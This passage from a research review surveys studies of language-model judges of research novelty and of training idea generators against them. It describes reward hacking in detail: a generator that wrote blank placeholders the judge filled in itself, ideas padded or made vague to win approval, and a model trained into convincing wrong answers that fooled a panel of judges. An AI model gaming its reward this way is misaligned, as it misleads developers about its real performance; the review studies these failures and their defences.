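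The praised abstracts were probably better. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing where the ideas came from, and chose the human idea every time. Opus 4.6 had got most of these pairs wrong.

But the test was easy, because Sonnet 4.5 had written each generated idea in one pass without reading any papers. Opus 4.6 made far more mistakes when GPT-5.4 wrote the ideas. On pairs of human abstracts from opposite ends of the ratings, Opus 4.6 scored 79% with the prompt that had earlier given it a perfect score and 82% with detailed criteria, so a developer could not have known in advance which prompt to trust.

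The prompt can also affect which idea generator appears better. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, ideas from Opus 4.5 beat those from Sonnet 4.5 in 38% of pairs under the detailed criteria, and in 67% when the prompt said that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Ties account for some of this change. With the GPT judges, the same comparison changed by at most 7 percentage points.

### Scores that avoid the extremes

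*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) tested whether judges could use the full range of a novelty scale. Its benchmark, RINoBench, has 1,381 ideas from past ICLR submissions whose reviewers nearly agreed on novelty scores. Each idea has a score from 1 (everything in it already exists in earlier work) to 5 (highly innovative). Seven models received the test-set ideas with related papers and the score definitions.

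None of the models correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas that deserved a score of 1. They mostly answered 3 or 4. The best model, GPT-5, had a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100, below the roughly 18.5 expected from picking scores at random. Macro-F1 combines how often a model is right when it gives a particular score with how many of the ideas deserving that score it finds, then averages the results equally across all five scores.

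Macro-F1 heavily penalizes models that avoid the extremes, because it gives the 15 lowest-rated ideas as much weight as the 87 rated 3. But GPT-5 also did poorly when measured by average error. It was off by 0.93 points, while answering 3 every time would have been off by only 0.86.

The models' written reasons looked much better than their scores. GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. It also added many points of its own, so some of this overlap may come from listing everything that might be relevant. Reviewers usually made one or two decisive points, and a model that includes these in a long list may still fail to identify them as decisive.

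*Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. GPT-5.4, for example, never correctly gave a score of 1 or 5. The paper suggests that the models' internal estimates of novelty are better than the ones they output, and tries to extract them.

1. The model reasons about the idea using descriptions of the five levels, but no numbers.
2. At the end of its reasoning, software reads its hidden state, the list of numbers from which it would produce the next word.
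3. A small classifier, trained on the hidden states for ideas with known scores, predicts the level.
4. The software adds that level's description to the text, and the model writes its reasons to fit.

The repair raised macro-F1 across nine open models by an average of 22.3% relative to the best alternative for each model. The models also used the extreme scores more often, although the three Qwen3 models still failed to identify any of the ideas that deserved a 1.

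The repaired judges scored only between 20.0 and 25.2. Guessing at random, in proportion to how often each score occurs, would average 20.0, and a classifier can learn those proportions from its training data without learning anything about novelty. Reading the hidden state gave an average of 20.0 at the start of the reasoning and 22.3 at the end, which is only modest evidence that the model forms an estimate as it reasons. The method may extract a little extra information, but it doesn't yet produce a judge that could safely filter ideas.

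### How much agreement to expect

Experts also disagree with each other about novelty, so a language model could be a useful judge without matching any of them perfectly. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,731 conference submissions and found that two reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better only 61% of the time.

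In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a language model judge comparing reports from automated research agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other. It matched the majority of five experts on eight of ten pairs. With only ten pairs, the true rate of agreement with individual experts could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with two human annotators on originality in 72.4% of comparisons.

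These results are hard to compare with the 22% to 40% agreement between judges and experts in Sinhahajari and colleagues' main test. The figure for GPT-5.1 excludes ties, whereas DeepSeek's many ties counted as disagreements whenever an expert chose a winner. The pairs also came from different sources, and a judge that ranks machine-written reports well could still misjudge them when comparing them with human work.

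In their much larger main study, Bao and colleagues asked 6,749 scientists to rate ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. Three prompted language-model judges rated the same ideas, and none of their ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. The judges' ratings clustered just above the middle of the scale, and explicitly encouraging the judges to use extreme scores barely widened the spread.

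Training on the scientists' ratings helped more than changing the prompt. A fairly small model trained this way agreed with the scientist about which idea was more novel in 69% of biology pairs and 64% of social science pairs. Both figures are above the 61% for conference reviewers, but the reviewers were comparing other people's papers, which may be harder.

A judge trained like this also learns the scientists' preferences. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel, and they gave more weight to an idea's chance of being true than to its novelty. A laboratory that selected ideas by predicted willingness to adopt would probably get sensible extensions of existing work and few surprising ideas.

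### Framing, leniency and shifting standards

Researchers have offered several explanations for these failures, and no single one fits all the evidence.

| Possible explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Judges reward ambitious framing | Jiang: grand, vague ideas got high marks | Sinhahajari and colleagues: broader questions got lower marks |
| Judges avoid saying that an idea is not novel | Schopf and Färber; Bao and colleagues: scores bunched around or above the middle | Sternlicht and colleagues: GPT-5.4 rejected more than half of the praised abstracts |
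| Judges' standards shift with the question | Sternlicht and colleagues: verdicts reversed on identical pairs | Sternlicht and colleagues: Opus 4.6 seldom chose the generated idea under any prompt |

Jiang and Sinhahajari and colleagues found faults that seem almost opposite, with one judge overrating vague frameworks and the others overrating narrow questions. Both faults could come from rewarding signs of novelty, such as a grand claim or a sentence about a gap in the literature. Relying on signs can also penalize an honest idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that a judge in a pilot took a citation as a sign that an idea lacked originality. Removing such signs before judging might help, but Sternlicht and colleagues' rewritten plans show that the verdicts may still be unstable.

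Avoiding the lowest score in RINoBench is compatible with Sternlicht and colleagues' harsh result for GPT-5.4, because the two tests used different standards. A score of 1 in RINoBench means that an idea contains nothing new, while Sternlicht and colleagues asked whether an idea was novel enough for a leading conference and warned the judge not to count trivial combinations as novel. Evidently, a prompt can make a judge stricter without making it more accurate.

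Uniform leniency would do little harm to a ranking, since adding two points to every mark leaves the order unchanged. Bunched marks do more damage because good and bad ideas get the same mark. Pairwise comparison can separate them, but GPT-5.4's verdicts depended most on the wording when it compared ideas in pairs.

Repeating the same question won't correct for shifts in a judge's standards. GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 50 points even though each verdict combined six calls. A laboratory could ask the question in several ways and keep only the ideas that win each time. This would remove some ideas that won by accident, but a judge that favors grand, vague proposals may favor them under every wording, and a generator trained on its verdicts could learn to produce them.

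## Training idea generators against a judge

The judges in the previous section made scattered mistakes. When a judge's score is used as the reward for training an idea generator, training rewards the generator for exploiting such mistakes. In one experiment, a generator earned nearly the maximum reward by leaving the space for its idea blank.

### How a mistake becomes a target

Most of the systems below use group relative policy optimisation or a variant of it. The method repeats a short loop.

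1. The generator, a language model, reads a research question and writes several ideas, often eight.
2. A judge scores each idea.
3. Software subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. Training makes the text of the above-average ideas more likely and the text of the others less likely.
5. The updated generator moves on to the next question.

If the judge wrongly accepts one odd output, step 4 makes similar outputs slightly more common. The judge then sees and accepts more of them, and they can eventually dominate. The effect is strongest on difficult questions. In a group of eight ideas, an accepted idea scores 7/8 above the average if it is the only one accepted, but only 1/8 above if seven are accepted. An undeserved reward therefore counts seven times as much in the first case as in the second. The first case is likely to be common in research, where few ideas succeed.

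Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether they could predict which of a judge's flaws a generator would exploit first. Before training, they measured how often the generator produces a given kind of bad output and how often the judge accepts it, then multiplied the two rates. If a generator writes 256 outputs per training step, a kind that makes up 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A kind that makes up 0.2% and fools the judge 95% of the time earns about one reward every two steps. The generator will probably exploit the first flaw sooner, even though the judge accepts the second kind of output more often.

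The product identified the first exploited flaw in all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred. The judge's error rate alone identified it in six, and the generator's habits alone in two. The judges' overall accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. One judge with 98% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while another with 93% accuracy was exploited in one of three.

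These were mathematics problems with reference answers, and the researchers had already trained the generator to produce the bad outputs. Without that earlier training, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The result still matters for idea generators, because exploitation depends partly on what the generator tends to write, and testing a judge on a fixed set of ideas doesn't measure that.

### An idea left blank

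In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose methods for answering research questions. They took the questions from papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences, leaving out each paper's solution. The judge received the question, the paper's abstract and the generated idea. It gave a reward of 1 if the idea's method was essentially the same as the abstract's, and 0 otherwise.

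This rewards similarity to good papers rather than novelty, because Salimi and colleagues considered language models more reliable at detecting similarity. They used only papers that appeared after the generator's training data ended, so to match one, the generator still had to come up with something it had not read. But a better method than the published one would receive no reward. They also acknowledge that the reward may favour ideas that resemble well-known work over radical ones.

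They tried more than 50 prompts for the judge, and the generator found ways around many of them. Its ideas became very long, so vague that they fitted almost anything, or full of specific details irrelevant to the question. In one run it stopped proposing ideas and wrote placeholders such as "your answer here".

The placeholders worked because the judge was also a text generator. It was given a question, an abstract that served as a good answer, and a placeholder where the idea should have been. While reasoning about the match, it replaced the placeholder with its own idea, which resembled the abstract because it had just read it. It then judged that idea a close match and gave the generator a reward of 1. Like Eurisko's H59, the generator got credit for a discovery made elsewhere in the system, but unlike H59 it didn't alter any records.

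The generator may have copied its placeholders from a template, although Salimi and colleagues describe it as writing them intentionally. The generator's published instructions include a template with a bracketed blank for the idea. If the run used similar instructions, a few mistaken rewards for copying the template would have been enough to reinforce it.

The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training questions, then rose sharply and levelled off near 1.0 by the eleventh. This result should have looked suspicious as well as impressive, because most research questions have many reasonable answers, and even an excellent generator would be unlikely to match a particular paper's answer every time. Salimi and colleagues found the cause by reading outputs that had earned a reward of 1, and changed the judge.

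### Perfect precision on 177 ideas

To compare judges, Salimi and colleagues collected 177 ideas from several training runs, including some that had exploited earlier judges. Seven experts decided by majority vote which ideas matched their abstracts. The main measure was precision, the share of accepted ideas that deserved acceptance, because a false acceptance teaches the generator something wrong.

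A judge that gave its verdict in one call had a precision of 0.85. A version with a single "analyst", which breaks both texts down into their methods before comparing them, reached 0.906. The final judge, with two analysts that debate and an evaluator that decides, reached 1.00 in all five repetitions of the test. But it accepted only 30% of the ideas that deserved a reward, compared with 49% for the single call. Salimi and colleagues accepted this tradeoff because a missed reward slows training, while a false one can misdirect it.

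Perfect precision on this set is only limited evidence that the judge would make few mistakes in training. The published accuracy and recall imply that about 56 of the 177 ideas were real matches, and that the final judge accepted about 17 of these and none of the other 121 or so. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching ideas would still have about a 30% chance of making no errors on 121 of them. The full training set had 2,476 questions with eight ideas for each, so a 1% error rate would produce nearly 200 undeserved rewards in every pass.

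Precision also depends on what share of the ideas are real matches. The single-call judge wrongly accepted about 4% of the non-matching ideas in the set, where nearly a third of all ideas were real matches. If only 2% of a new generator's ideas were real matches, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.20, so about four out of five rewards would go to non-matching ideas.

The more basic difficulty is that the test set stays fixed while the generator keeps changing. The 177 ideas came from generators that had trained against earlier judges, so they contain the tricks that worked on those judges. A generator training against the new judge will drift towards whatever that judge gets wrong. If someone had assembled the test set from the first five passes of the placeholder run, it would probably have contained few or no placeholders, and a judge that rewarded placeholders could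 have passed. A fixed test can rule out known exploits, but a developer also has to keep reading highly rewarded outputs during training.

On 30 open questions from doctoral students, experts rated the final system's ideas higher on average than the untrained model's for novelty (3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.83) and effectiveness (3.38, compared with 2.93), but slightly lower for feasibility (3.13, compared with 3.29). This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training, because the trained model wrote ten ideas per question and submitted the one it rated most novel, while the untrained model wrote one.

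### Convincing wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used school mathematics problems to measure how far a judge's score can drift from the truth. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered the problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training pushed it towards the answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. Zhou checked the results against an answer key that was not used in training.

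After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 0.20. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose slightly and the pass rate didn't inflate, so rewarding the judge's approval caused the inflation.

Zhou derives a limit on how large the gap can become. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

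pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

and subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

The gap is largest when the judge passes every answer, and it then equals the share of wrong answers. Accuracy before training was 0.209, so the maximum gap was 0.791. The observed gap was 0.735, or 93% of that maximum. Of every 1,000 answers after training, 202 were right and the judge passed 938, so it passed at least 736 of the 798 wrong ones.

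A panel of judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou had models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) check the answers and accepted an answer only if all three agreed. The panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run, up from 44% before training, and 65% on average over three runs. Zhou attributes this to a shared blind spot, since all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. That explains only part of the 55%, because each judge was so lenient that three independent judges with the same error rates would still have accepted about 47%.

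Training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. A larger judge not used in training also accepted many more wrong answers. The model had evidently learned to write errors that are convincing in general, which is more worrying than a trick that works on one judge.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's fix was to have the judge write its own answer before using the one under review, and accept only if the two matched. The table shows how often each kind of check accepted a wrong answer after training.

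| Check | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B scores the answer it is shown | 0.91 |
| A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scores it | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B, told to recompute before scoring | 0.72 |
| Three families, all must accept | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B writes its own answer, then compares | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B solves the problem without seeing the answer | 0.01 |

A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems, so its rate of false acceptance could not exceed 7%. Telling it to recompute didn't make it independent, apparently because seeing the answer influenced the recomputation. The repair also replaced the judge's own score with a check that two numbers matched, which probably helped too.

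When Zhou used blind solving as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This fix prevented gaming, but the model's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat.

Zhou designed the experiment to expose gaming. The model had to answer in a short fixed format with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so it got only a fifth of the problems right even though it could solve most of them. With reasoning switched on, accuracy was 0.84 and the gap was 0.09, against a limit of 0.16. Gaming also wasn't inevitable. When a Gemma model replaced Qwen, the pass rate inflated in three of five runs and didn't change in the other two.

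The repair also works only if the judge can do the task. In a programming test, Zhou used judges to choose the best of 16 programs. The smallest judge became slightly less reliable when it wrote its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. Writing a solution first reduced a larger judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23, which is still a large error.

### When there is no answer key

The limit on the gap also applies to research ideas, because it follows from arithmetic on yes-or-no verdicts. If one idea in ten is worth pursuing, the judge's pass rate can exceed the true share by up to 0.9. The experiment doesn't show how close to that limit a generator of research ideas would get. Without an answer key, a laboratory would see only the pass rate rising from 0.72 to 0.94 and could easily mistake it for progress.

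Zhou's repair works much less well for judging ideas, because two good proposals for the same question may have nothing in common, whereas two answers to a school mathematics problem either match or don't. A judge of novelty that wrote its own idea first and accepted only matching ideas would reward whatever it finds obvious. Salimi and colleagues in effect used a published abstract as the independent answer. Because the answers were open-ended, a language model had to make the comparison, and the placeholder exploit got past it.

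Before seeing a proposal, a judge could commit to a list of the closest existing work or of the requirements that any good answer must meet, rather than to an idea. Zhou suggests fixed grading criteria and tests that a computer can run, but leaves both to later research. Replacing the judge with a formula for novelty might not solve the problem, since *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that a model can inflate some novelty bonuses by writing incoherent text.

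### Grading plans by criteria taken from papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, had already trained a model with criteria fixed in advance. A language model extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each of several thousand papers. The generator saw the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model acted as the grader, with access to the criteria, and checked each relevant part of the plan for faults such as vagueness or wasted effort. The reward was

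share of criteria satisfied − 1 if the plan broke the format rules

so a plan that met seven of ten criteria earned 0.7, or −0.3 if it was also longer than 750 words. Goel and colleagues introduced the word limit because the plans had grown much longer in early experiments. Each extra paragraph had some chance of satisfying another criterion and cost nothing.

Goel and colleagues watched for gaming by having a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, grade plans during training. Its scores and the training grader's rose together until about step 120. After that, the training grader's scores kept rising, but the stronger model's did not keep up, and the plans began to include unnecessary details. They therefore used the version from step 100.

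In the final test, 25 machine-learning experts spent a total of 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. This is some of the best evidence that training against a language-model judge can produce something people value, at least when the developers stop early. However, the experts found the trained model's plan more feasible in only 36% of comparisons. The training grader had scored the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while the stronger grader scored them as less efficient, and the experts agreed with the stronger grader on this point.

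A stronger grader is useful for detecting when a model is gaming its judge, but a laboratory training its best model has no stronger model to use. Goel and colleagues say human experts would then have to do the checking. They also left the choice of goals to people, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether a judge can reward a worthwhile question.

A model can also game criteria that repeat the question. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria in earlier datasets of this kind could be inferred from the question alone. If a goal asks for a fully automated method and one criterion is that the method must be fully automated, a model can satisfy the criterion by repeating the phrase. *PaperGym* bases its questions on each paper's goal and background and its criteria on the paper's methods and experiments, which cut the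 share of inferable criteria to 3.7%. This removes an easy source of reward, but it ties the criteria more closely to what one group of researchers did, so a sound plan that uses a different method may score badly.

### Training on the taste of the citing public

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on citations instead of prompting one. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other, and trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. A model with four billion parameters improved from 58% to 77%. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose correctly with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would have scored 25%. The model did slightly better on papers published after the training period, and it also predicted reviewers' scores fairly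 well.

The judge was then used to train an idea generator. For each starting paper, the generator wrote a group of follow-up ideas, and the judge compared every pair of ideas in the group. An idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

With this kind of reward, the average doesn't show whether the ideas have degenerated. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward in a group is always one half, whether the ideas are all excellent or all worthless. A sudden jump in average reward, which could have revealed the placeholder exploit, can't occur here. Detecting degeneration requires comparing the trained generator with something outside the group.

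Tong and colleagues used three other language models to judge the trained generator against the untrained one. The larger of their two trained generators won 81.5% of the comparisons. When they trained the same generator against a version of the small judge that hadn't yet learned from citations, the generator still won 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the judge learning taste from citations. The untrained judge may already have had reasonable taste, or both judges may have taught the generator a style that language models prefer. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because, in Zhou's results, errors that fooled one judge usually fooled the others.

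The judge may be less accurate on generated abstracts than on published ones, because published abstracts describe finished work and the generator's describe work that nobody has done. With no finished experiment to constrain it, the generator can propose any method. If the judge has learned to recognise fashionable topics and ambitious claims, the generator could score well by supplying them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas.

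### Paying for improvement

*DeepInnovator* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent gaming by dividing the judge's work between two models. The generator reads a summary of earlier research and drafts an idea. A comment model points out weaknesses, and the generator revises the draft. A separate reward model, which can see the idea from the real paper, scores the old and new drafts. The generator's reward is the difference between the two scores, summed over all revisions.

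The generator receives comments on how to improve, but they don't affect the score. According to Fan and colleagues, this stops the generator from earning reward by echoing the comments or inserting phrases that the commenter likes, which is true if the commenter and the reward model have different preferences. But the generator still trains on the reward model's scores, so it can learn that model's weaknesses by trial and error. One weakness was that the length of an idea affected its score, so Fan and colleagues had to penalise ideas shorter than 3,000 or longer than 5,000 characters. Their main experiments don't compare training with and without the separation of comments from scores, so its contribution is unknown.

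Rewarding improvement also creates a new incentive. If the reward model scores each draft consistently, the intermediate scores cancel out:

total reward = score of final draft − score of first draft

A generator rewarded for improving its own first draft could learn to write a poor one, because raising an idea's score from 2 to 8 earns a reward of 6, while raising it from 7 to 8 earns only 1. Fan and colleagues report that later drafts beat the first one more and more often over the first few revisions, but either real refinement or poor first drafts could produce that pattern. The final ideas are better evidence. By majority vote, five language models rated them more novel than the untrained model's ideas in 81% of cases and more feasible in 88%.

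Experts in law, education and biotechnology also generally preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained model's. Against GPT-4o, a larger model, the trained model won 24 of 41 decided comparisons on novelty, a lead that could easily be due to chance. On feasibility it won only 9 of 35, and none in education.

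## Testing research ideas by carrying them out

The experts who preferred the trained generators' ideas had only read proposals, so they too may have rewarded convincing descriptions of ideas that wouldn't work. Researchers at Stanford tested this by collecting ratings of ideas before and after people carried them out. A language model's ideas were at first rated well above ideas from human experts, but they no longer scored higher once both sets had been carried out.

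### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 language-processing researchers to write one idea each. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same seven topics, all about better ways to prompt language models. It drafted 4,000 ideas per topic and ranked the 200 or so that were not near-duplicates. A language model then rewrote every idea in a uniform style, and 79 researchers rated the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from.

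The reviewers gave the agent's top-ranked ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the agent's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Their overall scores correlated only weakly with feasibility (0.10) but strongly with excitement (0.85). The experts may not have offered their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 thought of theirs on the spot.

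The reviewers also agreed very little with each other. Si and colleagues split them in half and used one half's scores to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas. The other half agreed with this sorting 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas from the earlier study to 43 researchers within their preferred topics. Nineteen received an expert's idea and 24 received one from the model. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers rated without knowing the source of the idea.

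| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas: before / after | Model's ideas: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 / 4.90 | 5.78 / 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 / 4.48 | 5.65 / 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 / 4.78 | 6.00 / 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 / 3.97 | 5.38 / 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas ended with lower scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the model's lead disappeared, but doesn't establish that its ideas were worse.

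Lower scores for effectiveness are easy to explain, because reviewers of a proposal often assume the method will work. The lower novelty scores are harder to explain, since running an experiment doesn't make a method less original. Perhaps the reviewers recognised familiar work more easily in a finished paper, or disappointing results lowered their opinion of everything else. Either way, their novelty ratings depended on more than the idea itself.

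The researchers also scaled back six of the model's 24 ideas, replacing the planned human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out these six projects did not change the conclusions.

The study covers only prompting methods and a model from 2024. Its final scores are still opinions, although the reviewers now had results to base them on.

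### A laboratory that runs ideas automatically

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, used the experiment's result as the score. One of their two problems was to get a small language model to predict text as accurately as possible within 25 minutes of training. The other was to improve group relative policy optimisation, the training method described earlier, for a model learning to solve mathematics problems. For each idea, a language model drafted ten sets of changes to the existing code, and the system ran the first set that fitted that code.

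In an evolutionary search of up to ten rounds, the generator saw earlier ideas and their results, then wrote both variations on the successful ones and entirely new ideas. The best mathematics recipe raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. The best text-prediction recipe cut the time to reach a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the human record was about 2.1 minutes. On text prediction, the search also beat asking GPT-5 for the same number of ideas without feedback, so seeing the results helped the model improve its ideas.

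The best mathematics recipe appeared in the second round, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed two standard parts of the algorithm and carefully tuned its settings. No later round beat it. Luck may have slightly raised its 69.4% accuracy, because Si and colleagues reported the same score that the search used to choose among about 500 ideas.

Reinforcement learning on the results went worse. The generator, Qwen3-30B, wrote 128 text-prediction ideas in each round. Its average reward rose, but the reward of its best idea showed no clear upward trend. The number of ideas that either swapped one standard normalisation step for another or averaged the model's parameters over the course of training rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 after 68 rounds.

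The generator also reasoned less before proposing an idea. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated, and a failed run earned no reward.

### Why safe ideas won

The reward in the text-prediction problem was 1 divided by the trained model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. The original program had a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. The best idea from the evolutionary search had a loss of 3.141, which gives a reward of 0.318. Matching that record would therefore raise the reward by only 0.011 over changing nothing, while a crash would lower it by 0.307. An idea that good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to earn a higher average reward than a harmless change.

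Fewer crashes could explain the entire rise in average reward, from 0.194 to 0.246. If every idea that ran had matched the original program, these averages would mean that 63% of ideas ran at first and 80% at the end.

The experiments themselves were not at fault. The reward counted a failure to write working code as evidence against an idea, and training maximised the average when a laboratory cares mostly about its best result. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) therefore trains on a score that favours the best results, which in simplified form is

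score = (1/β) × log(average of e^(β × reward))

With a small β, the new score is close to the average, and as β grows it approaches the maximum. Suppose one approach always earns 0.307, and a bolder one earns 0.318 half the time and otherwise fails. The safe approach has a much higher ordinary average, but the bolder one has a higher new score once β exceeds about 62.

*CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity signal based on a model of how the generator's internal state changes from one word to the next. On two mathematical problems, its code stayed more varied than the previous method's. But Amayuelas and colleagues' objection to *CDE* also applies to *CURIO*, because the signal concerns the generator's own text.

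### Hypotheses with known answers

Experiments can also show whether a selection method picks out true ideas. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (Yang and Shi, 2026) uses NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, two public tables that record how every design in a small family of neural networks performs. Each hypothesis states that one change to a network helps more, or less, when another setting has a certain value, and can be checked against the table. Of the 1,740 possible hypotheses about NAS-Bench-201, 198 are true.

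Yang and Shi wanted to know whether a model could find truths that other models did not expect. A panel of models estimated the probability of every possible claim, and the researchers adjusted these estimates to match how often such claims held. They then calculated

excess truth = sum of (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's adjusted estimate. A true claim that the panel thought 30% likely adds 0.7, and a false one subtracts 0.3.

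When Claude Sonnet 5.5 simply proposed ten claims about NAS-Bench-201, about 7.9 were true, compared with the 6.8 that the panel would have expected. In the improved procedure, Sonnet drafted 30 claims and then kept ten in a separate step. It was told to keep claims that it considered at least 55% likely but expected other models to put below 50%. About 8.3 of these were true, compared with an expected 5.4. Most of the gain came from choosing less expected claims, since the truth rate rose only slightly.

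Yang and Shi preregistered the study, writing down their criteria before running the tests. The gain met those criteria, but it involved one generator and one table, and it depended on a few recurring claims. The gain over the first set of direct proposals almost disappeared without the ten claims that contributed most. The largest contribution came from avoiding a popular claim that the panel rated 97% likely. That claim counted as false only because its effect on one of three datasets fell 0.07 percentage points short of the threshold.

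It is also unclear whether Sonnet followed its instructions. When asked separately, it gave only 27% of the claims it had kept a probability of at least 55%, compared with 45% of the claims it had dropped.

Yang and Shi also had an optimiser rewrite the generator's instructions to raise a language-model judge's ratings for novelty and quality. The new instructions banned two types of claim because experts would find them obvious, and these were the types most often true. The judge's ratings rose in every comparison it scored, but on NAS-Bench-201 the share of true claims fell from 79% to 43% for Sonnet, from 87% to 28% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 69% to 26% for GPT-6 Astra.

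This evidence comes from a single run of the optimiser, so other runs might do less damage. It is still clearer than Jiang's comparison of a judge's scores with later papers, because these claims were false by a fixed standard.

### Choosing experiments for a given problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models decide what to try next. In each of eight AI research tasks, a model described experiments in words, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Each attempt had 40 hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. The best human attempt at each task was the standard.

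They measured efficiency by comparing the computing time needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's hours / model's hours

If an expert's attempt took all 40 hours to reach its final score and a model reached that score in 17.4 hours, the multiplier would be 2.3. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison disadvantaged the model, because its figure averages six attempts per task while the human standard is the best attempt. Its final results were only 1.14 times as good as the experts', so its advantage was mainly in speed. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

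The experiments were not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 submissions by 18 models, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either, and 72% of them combined known methods. The tasks evidently reward good judgement about existing methods, so they don't show whether models or experts are better at inventing new ones.

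A clear score also helped. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of this drop, and the experts who set the standard could see their scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn count picking worthwhile problems as part of research taste, but their test supplies the problems. Models seem weaker at the related task of judging research proposals, for which no measured score exists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% agreement among humans.

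### What a result leaves out

Carrying out an idea takes far longer than reading it. The reviewers in the first Stanford study spent about 32 minutes on each proposal, while the researchers in the second spent nearly 200 times as long on each project. Automated trials also take a lot of computation. The 68 rounds of reinforcement learning on text prediction would have used about 29,000 GPU-hours if every idea had run for its full 25 minutes.

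A model could instead predict an experiment's result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that picked the more effective of two language-processing ideas 64.4% of the time, well ahead of human experts. Such a system could help a laboratory decide what to test first, but if its predictions were used as a training reward, they would be as open to gaming as any other judge's scores.

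In many fields, results come too slowly for this kind of training. A 25-minute experiment allows 57 rounds a day, while a field trial of a new wheat variety may allow one a year. A historian with a new interpretation of a treaty has no experiment to run.

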